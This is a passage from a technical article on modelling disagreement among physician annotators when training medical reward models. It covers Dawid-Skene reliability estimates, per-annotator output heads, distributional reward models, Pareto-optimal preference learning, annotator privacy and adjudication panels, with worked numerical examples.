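$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{votes}) \propto P(\text{error}) \times \prod_j P(\text{vote}_j \mid \text{error})$$

For answer 2, the product is 0.5 × 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.44, or 0.134, if there is an error, and 0.5 × 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.56, or 0.014, if there isn't. The probability of an error is therefore 0.134/(0.134 + 0.014), or about 91%. By the third round, the estimated accuracy is 99% for physicians 1 and 2 and 33% for physician 3.

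The method can also overrule a majority. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, by Passonneau and Carpenter, gives an example in which two of three annotators put an item in category 1, but the model gives that category a probability of only 11%. This is because only 20% of items belong to category 1, and the third annotator seldom misses items that do.

Separate accuracy rates for each category matter when a physician favors one answer. If she reports dosing errors in almost every response, her reports are weak evidence of an error, but when she doesn't report one, the dosing is probably correct. In shuffled preference pairs, "A" and "B" have no fixed meaning, so one accuracy rate per physician is usually enough. To measure how much a physician favors treatment, a developer would first have to relabel the answers, for example as "treats more" and "treats less".

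*RE-PO* (2025) applies the idea to preference training by estimating the reliability of each of 227 annotators in MultiPref, a general-purpose dataset. On the AlpacaEval test of chat quality, one model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. The method rated most annotators as reliable and gave less weight to the votes of a smaller group. The gain doesn't show whether that group was careless or had a different view of what makes a good answer.

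### The assumption that a true answer exists

The algorithm treats each vote as evidence about an unknown correct answer. It assumes that physicians make mistakes independently, as Condorcet's jury theorem does, so it would still estimate that physicians 1 and 2 are 99% accurate if they had learned the same outdated dosing rule.

Now suppose the question is whether to prescribe antibiotics, and physician 3 belongs to a different clinical school. The same votes would produce the same numbers, and he would appear wrong two-thirds of the time. If the panel had included two members of his school and one of the other, the physician from the other school would have appeared wrong instead.

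*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who provide evidence about facts from those who have the authority to decide what a model should do. It recommends splitting an annotation task into parts and choosing the appropriate role for each. In the earache case, physicians' votes on whether a dose is correct are evidence, so Dawid and Skene's method suits them. The method doesn't suit the choice between a shorter earache and fewer side effects, because that choice has no underlying correct answer to estimate.

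In an early study, *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (1980), Wilson, Williams and colleagues, including Skene, asked ten anesthetists to judge fitness for surgery from data on 200 patients. They estimated each patient's "true" fitness and also identified clusters of anesthetists who agreed well with one another.

### One output for each doctor

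In a model with annotator-specific heads, shared layers turn the input into a list of numbers, and each physician has a small output layer, or head, that uses those numbers to predict that physician's judgment. Training doesn't require a hidden answer. If only physicians 2 and 5 judged a case, the training penalty comes only from their two heads. The shared layers learn from every vote, so each physician's head benefits from cases that only other physicians judged.

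*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) tested this design on diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. Ophthalmologists and final-year trainees had graded the 126,522 training photographs of the back of the eye on a five-point scale. Each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images got a separate head, and the remaining doctors shared a 31st. For each of the 3,547 test images, three retina specialists discussed any disagreements until they settled on one grade.

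Guan and colleagues trained the baseline model on the average of the doctors' grades, a soft label. They compared it with three alternatives and averaged each result over ten training runs. Referral error is the error rate for deciding whether a patient has at least moderate disease.

| Training method | Five-grade error | Referral error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the doctors' grades | 23.83% | 9.92% |
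| Labels re-estimated with an EM algorithm | 23.74% | 10.12% |
| One head per doctor, equal weights | 21.86% | 9.75% |
| One head per doctor, learned weights | 20.58% | 9.07% |

To learn the weights, the researchers froze the heads and used them to predict the grades of the doctors who had actually seen each image. The prediction left out those doctors' own heads:

$$\text{prediction} = \frac{\sum_{i \notin I} w_i\, p_i}{\sum_{i \notin I} w_i}$$

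Here $I$ is the set of doctors who graded the image, $p_i$ is the prediction of doctor $i$'s head, and $w_i$ is its weight. A head gets a larger weight if it helps predict other doctors' grades. A head that makes unusual mistakes can also get a larger weight, because its mistakes partly cancel out those of the other heads. Guan and colleagues also tried weights that vary from image to image, but these performed slightly worse.

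The heads therefore beat both soft labels and an EM method related to Dawid and Skene's. But the test measured agreement with a single reference grade, so it shows that heads can help average away error, not that they captured defensible differences. Two doctors disagreed on 44.6% of grades, and a doctor who saw the same image again disagreed with her own earlier grade 29.3% of the time. Occasion noise therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the disagreement, and heads can learn only from the remaining third. Shuffling the doctors' names before training would show how much of the improvement depended on who graded which image.

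### From images to text

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, applied the design to 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labeled as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. They compared three versions of it with a model trained on majority-vote labels. They measured how well each model predicted the majority vote using F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms.

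| Model | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared layers and one joint output layer | 56.9 | 22.8 minutes |
| Shared layers and a separate head for each annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

The separate models did worst, probably because each learned from only one annotator's labels. With shared layers, the 18 heads added less than two minutes to the training time.

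The spread of the heads' predictions also tracked the annotators' disagreement better than the majority-vote model's confidence did. This could help a medical developer find questions that need a second look. But a simpler model that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained to predict disagreement directly did about as well as the heads, with a correlation of 0.47. A developer who only wants to know where physicians will disagree may not need to model each physician.

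### A reward model with one score per physician

A reward model can use the same architecture. Shared layers turn question $x$ and answer $a$ into a list of numbers, $h(x,a)$, and physician $j$'s head weights those numbers to give her score:

$$r_j(x,a) = w_j \cdot h(x,a), \qquad L = -\sum_{\text{votes}} \log \sigma\big(r_j(x,a) - r_j(x,b)\big)$$

In each vote, physician $j$ preferred answer $a$ to answer $b$. Her general strictness cancels out of the score difference, but her model head can learn that she consistently prefers answers that delay antibiotics.

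In the knee example, six physicians ranked the operation first and physical therapy second, while four ranked physical therapy first and the operation last. Separate scores can fix the distortion that pooling their votes caused, because each head has to fit only one physician's ranking. Suppose every head gives 10, 5 and 0 to its physician's first, second and third choices. If each head then predicts the probability that its physician prefers the operation to physical therapy, the average of the ten predictions is almost exactly 60%, which matches the vote.

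But training a language model usually requires one score per answer. The average score is 6 for the operation, 7 for physical therapy and 2 for painkillers, so physical therapy wins, just as it did under the Borda count. Averaging discards the split that the developer had preserved until this last step. Counting how many heads prefer each answer puts the operation first. Learned weights like Guan and colleagues' would favor heads that predict the rest of the panel, which could leave a small school with little influence.

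*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of preference training, leaves open whether training should target average preferences, a subgroup's, an individual's, or a compromise that holds up across groups. Annotator-specific heads let a developer make that choice after training and compare the results, but they can't determine which choice is right.

### Eleven intensive care consultants

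In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model for each of 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital, using only that consultant's grades. The consultants all graded the same 60 records of intensive care patients on a scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). The records contained six values, including heart rate, blood pressure and doses of two drugs. The researchers then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from HiRID, an outside dataset.

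Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. A hospital's software could therefore have been quite different depending on which consultant's grades it was built from. These figures may exaggerate the differences between the consultants, though, because a model trained on 60 examples can change a lot when a few grades change.

Sylolypavan and colleagues then checked how well a model could reproduce each consultant's original grades, which they called learnability. The F1 scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on the outside data, while one trained on the majority vote of only the consultants with learnability above 0.7 scored 0.438. In a later test with five hours of data per patient, the selective vote did clearly better under one scoring rule and slightly better under another.

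Learnability is a limited measure of quality, because a consultant who graded every patient C would be perfectly learnable, while one who weighed the six values in a complicated but sensible way would be hard to learn from 60 records. The outside test also didn't quite match the consultants' task. They had graded how ill patients were, but the test scored their grades against outcomes, counting A as correct for patients who left intensive care alive within the hour and E for those who died.

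Removing inconsistent consultants didn't remove the disagreement either. Two of the most learnable consultants gave the middle grade to 3.3% and 36.7% of patients, respectively, and their models agreed with a kappa of only 0.27. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that such differences may be valid and clinically useful, but a majority vote would erase them even if only the learnable consultants voted.

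### Too few votes per physician

HealthBench averages about 327 judgments per physician, far fewer than the 1,000 that Guan and colleagues required for a separate head. The shared layers in Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' models produced 768 numbers, so each head had more weights to learn than the average HealthBench physician has judgments. The same researchers saw this shortage of labels in a second dataset, in which 82 annotators labeled emotions. The heads beat majority-vote training on only two of six emotions. After the researchers dropped the 29 annotators with the fewest labels, the heads did better on four, though the results still largely overlapped.

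One remedy is to model each physician's score as a shared score plus a personal adjustment, and to penalize large adjustments. The score for a physician with ten votes then stays close to the shared score, while the score for one with thousands can move away from it. A physician embedding leaves even less to learn by describing each physician with a short list of numbers, perhaps five instead of 768. Physicians with similar numbers get similar predictions, so one's votes help predict another's.

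Developers can also give each group of like-minded physicians a shared head. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) sorted annotators into three or five clusters based on how often each pair agreed on texts both had labeled. Models with one head per cluster beat models with one head per annotator on 11 of 15 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech. But the researchers scored the models against the majority vote, so the result doesn't show that the clusters preserved minority views.

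The method also needs annotators who have judged the same items. HealthBench's 186 physicians form 17,205 possible pairs, and the average pair has judged only about two of the same cases, far too few to measure agreement. A developer can instead compare the scores each physician's model head gives to a common set of answers, or ask every physician to judge the same 100 preference pairs at the start. Clustering algorithms return clusters even from random votes, so the developer should also check that the clusters predict votes not used to form them.

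*CrowdAttention*, by Gil-Gonzalez, Cárdenas-Peña and colleagues (2025), avoids the shortage by having no parameters for individual annotators. It weights each label by the probability the model currently gives it. Suppose two students label a tissue image "tumor" and one labels it "stroma" (supporting tissue), while the model gives tumor a probability of 70% and stroma 20%. The weights are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, so the training target for tumor becomes 1.4/1.6, or 87.5%, instead of the 67% that equal weights would give.

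The method worked well on breast cancer images that 20 medical students had labeled. Its F1 score was 75.06 against senior pathologists' labels, compared with 75.57 for a model trained on reference labels. But the 75,243 training images had only 108,495 labels, so at least 56% of the images had a single label, and the weighting has no effect on those.

Gil-Gonzalez and colleagues describe the weights as measuring each annotator's reliability, but the calculation doesn't use the annotator's identity. Two physicians who choose the same answer to a question get the same weight, regardless of their track records. A physician loses influence simply for disagreeing with the model's current prediction. This is reasonable for students who mislabel tumors, but not for physicians who follow a minority school of thought.

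### Physicians with no voting history

The model has no head for a physician who joins the panel late. The developer can initially use the shared score for her, or a pooled head like the one Guan and colleagues used for doctors with few grades. No two specialties differed reliably in HealthBench, so her specialty may not be a good substitute for a voting history.

The developer would learn more about a new physician from a short set of starting questions. Suppose there are two clusters, and the developer picks preference pairs on which members of one cluster choose the first answer 80% of the time and members of the other choose it 20% of the time. If the new physician belongs to one of the clusters and her votes are independent, assigning her after five votes to the cluster whose usual choices match most of them would be right 94% of the time.

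To find out how well the model works for new physicians, the developer should leave some physicians out of training entirely. Holding back a few votes from every physician tests only whether the model can predict the votes of physicians who are already in the training data.

### The risk of identifying physicians

All these methods except CrowdAttention's require records of which votes came from the same person. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) used a dataset without annotator identifiers, so it used each vote's position in the record instead. According to the paper, this may have made the reliability estimates noisier.

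Replacing physicians' names with random codes doesn't guarantee anonymity. Eight yes-or-no votes can form 256 patterns, about as many as there are physicians in HealthBench. Someone who knows how a colleague voted on eight contested questions could often pick out her record and read the rest of her votes. A head trained on those votes is also a profile of her clinical judgment, which an employer or a malpractice lawyer might want to see.

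A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the individual heads private and releasing results only for groups large enough to hide their members. But removing too much information can prevent useful analysis. Sylolypavan and colleagues, for example, couldn't directly test whether senior consultants' grades made better labels, because their data didn't show which consultants were senior.

### When identity adds little

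Separate heads are worthwhile only if physicians differ consistently in what they prefer. HealthBench's 2.4% physician share does not measure this. A developer can test for it by training one model with physicians' identities and one without, then comparing how well they predict votes left out of training.

If the two models do equally well, a shared model with soft labels is the better choice, since it is simpler and stores no physician profiles. But a tie doesn't prove that physicians think alike. Each physician has 327 votes, so a real difference on one kind of question, such as when to treat an earache, could appear in only three or four votes, too few to show up in the comparison.

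## Reward models that output a distribution of scores

A distributional reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores, so it can represent disagreement without a record of who cast which vote. Much of the recent work builds on distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed for detecting hidden context.

### Two ways to output a distribution

In the mean-and-variance version of DPL, the network outputs two numbers for each answer, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a normal distribution (a bell curve). The predicted probability that a physician prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is the chance that a random score from $a$'s distribution is higher than one from $b$'s:

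$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. As with the Bradley-Terry model, the loss for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the recorded choice. Widening an answer's score distribution moves the predicted probabilities for all of its comparisons toward 50%, so training widens the distribution for answers with erratic results, such as one that beats strong answers but sometimes loses to weak ones.

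The categorical version uses a fixed row of evenly spaced scores, and the network outputs a probability for each. The predicted vote adds up all combinations of the two answers' scores, with ties counted as half:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_i \sum_j p(u_i \mid a)\, p(u_j \mid b) \times \begin{cases} 1 & u_i > u_j \\ 1/2 & u_i = u_j \\ 0 & u_i < u_j \end{cases}$$

Suppose the possible scores are 0, 1 and 2. One answer has probabilities of 40%, 0% and 60%, and a blander one has 10%, 80% and 10%. The first answer's distribution has two peaks, which a bell curve can't represent. The first answer scores higher with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Ties have probability 0.10, and counting half of them as wins brings the total to 0.59. A vote for the first answer therefore adds −log 0.59, or about 0.53, to the loss.

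### A cautious score can reverse the ranking

In a hypothetical example, a patient has had leg pain from a slipped disc for two months. Answer A recommends more exercise and painkillers, and its scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Answer B recommends an operation, and its scores have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
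| Mean | 1.0 | 1.2 | B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.8 | −0.3 | A |
| Predicted share of physicians | 45% | 55% | B |

In the last row, the difference of 0.2 divided by √(0.04 + 2.25) is 0.13, and $\Phi(0.13)$ is 55%. The middle row is a cautious lower bound, which penalizes answers with widely varying scores. Even a small penalty changes the result here, since A wins with any penalty above 0.15 standard deviations.

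The 55% depends heavily on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. If 80% of physicians score the operation at 1.95 and the other 20% at −1.8, the mean and standard deviation are still 1.2 and 1.5, but about 80% of physicians prefer the operation to A. If 20% score it at 4.2 and 80% at 0.45, the mean and standard deviation are again the same, but only about 20% prefer it. A developer who wants the predicted share should therefore check it against real vote splits.

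### The original experiments

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL on artificial data in which each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth their own number. Options of 0.8 or more were worth either double their number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip, so every option was worth its own number on average.

The ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count instead, which gives option 0.7 an average win share of 80% and option 0.9 only 50%, although 0.9 is worth more on average. DPL correctly gave wide distributions to the options whose value depended on the coin.

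To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, the researchers adapted $r^2$, the share of variance that a statistical model explains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average of } \sigma^2}$$

An $r^2$ near 1 means the answers account for most of the variation in scores, while a low value suggests that the scores also depend on something missing from the input. For the two slipped-disc answers alone, $r^2$ would be 0.01/(0.01 + 1.145), or just under 1%.

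They then trained DPL models on the chat data in which some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the models which was which:

| Training labels | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two criteria lowered $r^2$ in both versions, as expected. But the same helpfulness labels gave 0.89 in one version and 0.63 in the other, so no single cutoff can show that a dataset has a problem. A medical developer would need a baseline for comparison, such as a model trained only on votes about accuracy. A low $r^2$ also doesn't show what information is missing, so Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the answers with the widest distributions.

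Finally, they ranked answers by the first percentile of each distribution instead of the mean. This made the reward model less likely to favor harmful answers, with little or no loss in its ability to recognize helpful ones. The benefit came from using the low percentile, since both DPL versions favored harmful answers somewhat more often than the ordinary reward model did when answers were ranked by their mean scores.

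### Later versions

*Diverging Preferences* tested the mean-and-variance method on two general chat datasets with several annotators per pair. Models trained with the original loss predicted individual preferences with only 53% and 57% accuracy, while Bradley-Terry models reached 65% to 68%. They were better at finding pairs on which annotators clearly disagreed, with AUCs of 0.55 and 0.57, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the Bradley-Terry models. All of these AUCs are close to 0.5, the score for guessing.

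The original loss wrongly treats the two scores in a comparison as independent, although the same person judges both answers. Suppose two answers both recommend the slipped-disc operation, but one explains it more clearly. Physicians disagree about operating, so both answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, with a mean of 1.2 for the clearer answer and 1.0 for the other. The formula predicts that 54% of physicians prefer the clearer answer. But all of them might prefer it, because a physician who dislikes the operation marks down both answers equally. To fit unanimous votes, the model has to widen the gap between the means or shrink the standard deviations, which can hide the dispute about operating.

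*Diverging Preferences* changed the loss to allow for this correlation, which it estimated from how many annotators called the pair a tie. It also trained on whether each preference was slight or significant. Accuracy rose to 66% and 68%, and the AUC to 0.62 and 0.58. On the dataset with separate ratings for each answer, a categorical model trained on those ratings found disagreements best, with an AUC of 0.65.

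The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) starts with random noise and refines it in steps into a score for the answer, as image generators turn noise into a picture. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores. Researchers don't have to choose a shape for the distribution beforehand, so the scores can form several clusters, as real ratings often do. In one general dataset, 24% of answers had both low and high ratings for helpfulness.

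The model's predicted helpfulness ratings were an average of 0.80 points from the human ratings on a five-point scale, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, the model beat the baseline on this measure but did slightly worse on two others. Its scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the answers with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. A developer who used the clusters to find answers that raters disagreed on would therefore get many false alarms.

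Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's mean score, which improved the choice of the best answer by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test. When they left out the 30% of decisions where the competing answers' score distributions overlapped most, accuracy on the rest rose by 5 to 7 points on one benchmark. For a medical developer, sending uncertain pairs to more physicians therefore looks more promising than lowering the scores of uncertain answers.

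The comparison with human ratings used a model trained on explicit ratings, which most medical preference datasets lack. The researchers trained a second model only on preference pairs, and had to invent target scores for it by placing the preferred and rejected responses in each pair a fixed distance apart. The spread of that model's scores is harder to interpret as the spread of physicians' opinions.

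### The same votes fit different distributions

In the slipped-disc example, physicians are divided about the operation. If the standard deviations were swapped, so that the exercise plan had 1.5 and the operation 0.2, the predicted vote would still be 55% for the operation, because the formula adds the two variances. But the cautious scores would be −0.5 for exercise and 1.0 for the operation, so the operation would win. So even with unlimited votes on this pair, nobody could tell which answer is controversial.

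Adding a third answer can help distinguish the original version from the swapped one. Suppose a poor answer has a mean score of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. In the original version, the exercise plan beats the poor answer almost every time, and the operation beats it 93% of the time. After the swap, the exercise plan beats it 91% of the time, and the operation beats it almost every time.

For $n$ answers to one question, there are $n$ means and $n$ standard deviations. The zero point and the scale are arbitrary, which leaves $2n - 2$ unknowns to estimate from $n(n-1)/2$ vote splits, one for each pair of answers. Two answers give one split for two unknowns, and three answers give three splits for four. At least four answers are needed to have as many splits as unknowns, with six of each. ClinAlign has only two answers per question, so a model trained on it would have to use data from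 similar questions to estimate the standard deviations.

Fang and colleagues prove that no number of votes can determine the zero point or scale of the scores. Adding a constant to every mean, or doubling every mean and standard deviation, leaves all predictions unchanged. The ranking of answers to a single question also stays the same, because their cautious scores all shift or double too. But each question can have its own scale, so a standard deviation of 1.5 on one question doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement than 0.5 on another. And because the zero point is unknown, a score below zero doesn't mean that a physician finds the answer unacceptable.

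Their coarse quality ratings solve this by setting two thresholds, such as "acceptable" and "good". Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values of $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of $\Phi$, for the shares of physicians who place the answer above the lower threshold $\tau_1$ and the upper threshold $\tau_2$. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

With the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" at 0 and 1, an answer that 90% of physicians find at least acceptable and 30% find good has a mean score of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.55. If the shares are 60% and 45%, the mean is almost the same, 0.67, but the standard deviation is 2.64.

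In Fang and colleagues' experiments, a mean-and-variance model trained without these ratings predicted preferences about as well as a Bradley-Terry model, and its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. Adding the ratings weakened that correlation and improved accuracy in most tests. Ranking answers by a lower percentile of their score distributions then selected better ones, though another reward model, not people, scored their quality.

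Even a correctly estimated spread can have several causes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous either-or votes reveal how many people prefer an answer, but not whether the split comes from lasting differences between people, from people who would have chosen neither answer, or from both. Separating these causes fully requires repeat votes by the same person, which measure the lasting differences, and an option to abstain, which measures how many people have no preference.

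### Physicians' disagreement or the model's ignorance

A reward model may also be uncertain because it has seen few similar questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed DPL to show hidden context, which would remain even with unlimited data, rather than to measure this kind of uncertainty. But they do not establish when DPL recovers the true distribution, and a network can estimate the spread poorly for an unfamiliar question, just as it can the mean.

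Later papers interpret the spread in different ways. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents it as a measure of both the model's confidence and annotators' disagreement. *Z-Reward* (2026), which scores generated images, treats it only as the model's uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) instead puts upper and lower bounds on each score to express uncertainty from limited training data.

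One way to separate the two is to train an ensemble, several models that start from different random settings or see different samples of the data. The total variance then has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of } \sigma^2 + \text{variance of } \mu \text{ across models}$$

If five models all give the slipped-disc operation a mean near 1.2 and a standard deviation near 1.5, they all predict that physicians disagree about it. For a treatment of a rare disease, the five might each give a standard deviation of 0.2 but means of −0.9, 0.1, 1.2, 2.3 and 3.3. The total standard deviation is again about 1.5, but almost all of it comes from uncertainty about the mean, which more votes on similar questions should reduce. An ensemble can still underestimate this uncertainty, because models built from the same language model can make the same mistake.

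Cautious scoring makes sense for the rare disease, where a high mean score may be due to chance. It is harder to justify for the operation, where the model may accurately predict how physicians are divided.

### How caution can suppress a good treatment

Suppose a new drug works better than the old one, but some physicians distrust it. Physicians who have adopted the new drug score it 2, the others score it −1, and everyone scores the old drug 0.5. If $p$ is the share of adopters, the new drug's mean score is $3p - 1$ and its standard deviation is $3\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

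If the drugs are ranked by mean score, the new drug ranks higher once more than half of physicians have adopted it, the same threshold as in a majority vote. If they are ranked by the mean minus one standard deviation, the new drug needs about 85% adoption, and subtracting two standard deviations raises that to about 95%. Until adoption reaches the threshold, the reward model ranks the old drug higher, even if trials have already shown that the new one is better.

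The penalty can also lower a treatment's score when its supporters rate it more highly. If the adopters raise their score from 2 to 5 because patients recover so well, the standard deviation doubles. With 60% adopters, the mean rises from 0.8 to 2.6, but the score with a penalty of two standard deviations falls from −2.1 to −3.3. The categorical version can avoid this by using a low percentile as the score, which stays at −1 as long as the critics' share exceeds that percentile. But then the critics alone determine the score.

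Penalizing answers for possible low scores worked in Siththaranjan and colleagues' safety test because one of the two hidden criteria was harm. In medicine, a low score may instead reflect an outdated habit or different values, and the distribution doesn't show which. A developer could penalize only answers that physicians have marked as unsafe, after checking their objections against clinical trials.

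### Keeping each physician's judgments together

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that a separate distribution for each answer loses the connection between judgments by the same person. Their argument carries over to a treatment plan with several steps. Suppose two equally large groups of physicians score three possible steps for the slipped disc:

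| Step | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early scan | 1 | 0 |
| Early operation | 1 | 0 |
| Exercise program | 0 | 1 |

Each step's scores have the same distribution, half ones and half zeros. But a scan followed by an operation scores 2 with the first group and 0 with the second, while a scan followed by exercise scores 1 with both. DPL can't use the distributions of the steps to tell the two plans apart.

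The researchers' alternative, Pareto-Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), learns a set of complete reward functions, each of which should represent one consistent view. It doesn't require a record of who cast which vote. The algorithm starts with a random pool of candidate functions and puts the votes in random order. It then goes through the votes one by one, removing the candidates that don't match each vote and skipping any vote that no remaining candidate matches. The last candidate left goes into the next pool.

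The algorithm repeats this with new random orders until the pool is full, makes small random changes to the candidates, and starts again. When two votes conflict, the one that comes first in the order takes priority, so different orders favor different views, and a minority's votes sometimes come first.

On the coin-flip test from the DPL paper, POPL recovered both the "heads" and the "tails" values, while an older method based on the Bradley-Terry model recovered only one. A small set of votes from one group was enough to identify which of POPL's functions suited that group. On the chat data, POPL favored harmful answers less often than DPL when both used average scores, but the categorical version of DPL did slightly better with cautious scoring.

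Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues concede that the lost connection isn't a problem when a language model gives a single reply, because the risk then depends only on that reply's scores. But many medical conversations run over several turns, and even a single reply can contain a plan with several steps. If the reward model scores the whole plan at once, DPL can give the scan with the operation a wider distribution than the scan with exercise. The objection applies when a developer scores the steps separately and adds up the scores.

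POPL's proof that each group's best option belongs in the set assumes that the votes contain no mistakes, but a single misplaced click near the start of an order can eliminate a good candidate. POPL also can't recover how physicians' votes on different cases are connected if the data don't show it. If anonymous votes split evenly on both the earache and the sore throat, POPL could keep a reward function that favors antibiotics only for the earache, even if no physician on the panel holds that view. When the dataset records who voted, annotator-specific heads can learn these connections from each physician's own votes.

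## Adjudication panels and what they should record

Soft labels, annotator-specific heads and distributional reward models all start from votes that physicians cast alone. If a physician chose an answer because she misread the dose in it, these methods train the model on her mistake. An adjudication panel can catch such mistakes because its members look at the disputed case again. But most panels produce a single agreed label, which can hide a legitimate disagreement more completely than a majority vote does, because the final votes are unanimous.

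### Four procedures, from least to most effort

In the simplest procedure, one senior physician reads each disputed case and picks the label. This requires one extra reading per dispute. In the Egyptian survey *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, three ophthalmologists graded each eye photograph, and one of two consultants with at least 14 years' experience decided whenever the three did not all agree. ProMedical's senior physician had the same role.

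A tie-breaker's own views can dominate the data. Suppose 60% of physicians would wait before treating an earache, the rest would prescribe antibiotics immediately, and two randomly chosen physicians judge each of many similar questions. Both choose waiting on 36% of questions, both choose antibiotics on 16%, and they split on 48%. If the same senior physician settles every split and always prefers antibiotics, 64% of the labels favor antibiotics, although only 40% of physicians would choose them.

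*Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* limited the third reader's influence by taking the median of the three grades, which always lies between the first two readers' grades. But with only two options, the median is the third reader's choice whenever the first two disagree.

Alternatively, every panel member can judge the case again, alone and without seeing the other votes, and the majority of the new votes decides. With five physicians, each dispute requires five new readings. Nobody can defer to a colleague, and the developer learns how often each physician changes her mind. But a physician who overlooked a drug interaction can easily overlook it again, because no colleague can point it out.

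In the Delphi method, physicians exchange arguments without meeting. They vote and write down their reasons, a facilitator summarizes these without names, and everyone votes again. Each round requires another reading and more writing from each physician, and produces a new set of votes and reasons. Anonymity removes the influence of rank. However, the facilitator may judge a minority's best argument irrelevant and leave it out, and a physician who sees four votes against hers may switch sides without being convinced.

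Live discussion takes the most effort because everyone has to be available at once. The physicians usually vote alone first, then talk until they agree on one label. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues recorded 106 minutes of such discussion among three sleep technologists for *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019). The most dominant speakers, or those who seemed most expert, sometimes swayed the group. A later video call had similar problems.

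Panels may also not need to meet in person. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), retina specialists settled their disagreements through an online tool, each working at a convenient time. Their grades agreed with an in-person panel's, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.96. Panels that also filled in a form about individual image features reached agreement in fewer rounds.

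### What discussion changed in diabetic eye disease

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, compared majority grades with the grades that the same three retina specialists agreed on after discussion. The two grades differed on 113 of 1,813 photographs (6.2%), and the agreed grade was more severe in 97 of those. The difference was larger among patients who needed attention. Of the 210 photographs that the panel graded as moderate disease or worse after discussion, the majority had graded 25 (11.9%) as milder.

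The researchers also compared the panel's grades with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, and a retina specialist gave a likely reason for each of the 193 differences. Many were mistakes that a colleague can point out on the screen. The ophthalmologists missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, in 69 cases, and another 39 differences were about whether a mark was disease or an artifact, such as dust on the lens.

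Other disputes were about definitions. Fatty deposits near the center of the retina can indicate swelling, but some specialists counted deposits within two optic-disc widths of the center, while others counted only those within one. The panel chose the one-width limit for the test photographs, although the agreed labels on a separate set used two. A photograph with deposits between one and two widths from the center could therefore receive opposite labels, even if a panel fully agreed on each.

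That separate set contained 3,737 photographs, equal to 0.22% of the number used for training. Krause and colleagues used it to choose settings such as image resolution and network design, not to train the model's parameters. The final model's AUC for moderate or worse disease, measured against the panel's grades, was 0.986, compared with 0.942 for an earlier model.

Not all of this improvement can be attributed to the small set, because the new model also had more training data, sharper images and a newer design. Sharper images alone had raised the earlier model's AUC to 0.960. The researchers did not tune another model on majority grades for comparison.

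There is better evidence that the panel's agreed grades helped reveal an improvement in the model. Increasing the image resolution raised the AUC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 against the panel's grades, but by only about 0.01 against majority grades. Sharper images probably helped the model find microaneurysms that the majority had missed, so some of its correct findings were counted as errors against the majority grades.

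### Why more than a third of sleep disputes stayed open

After their trial discussions, Schaekermann and colleagues designed an anonymous procedure and tested it with 36 sleep technologists in panels of three. Each panel classified every 30-second window of one patient's overnight recording as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three stages of non-REM sleep. The technologists disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows, or 44%.

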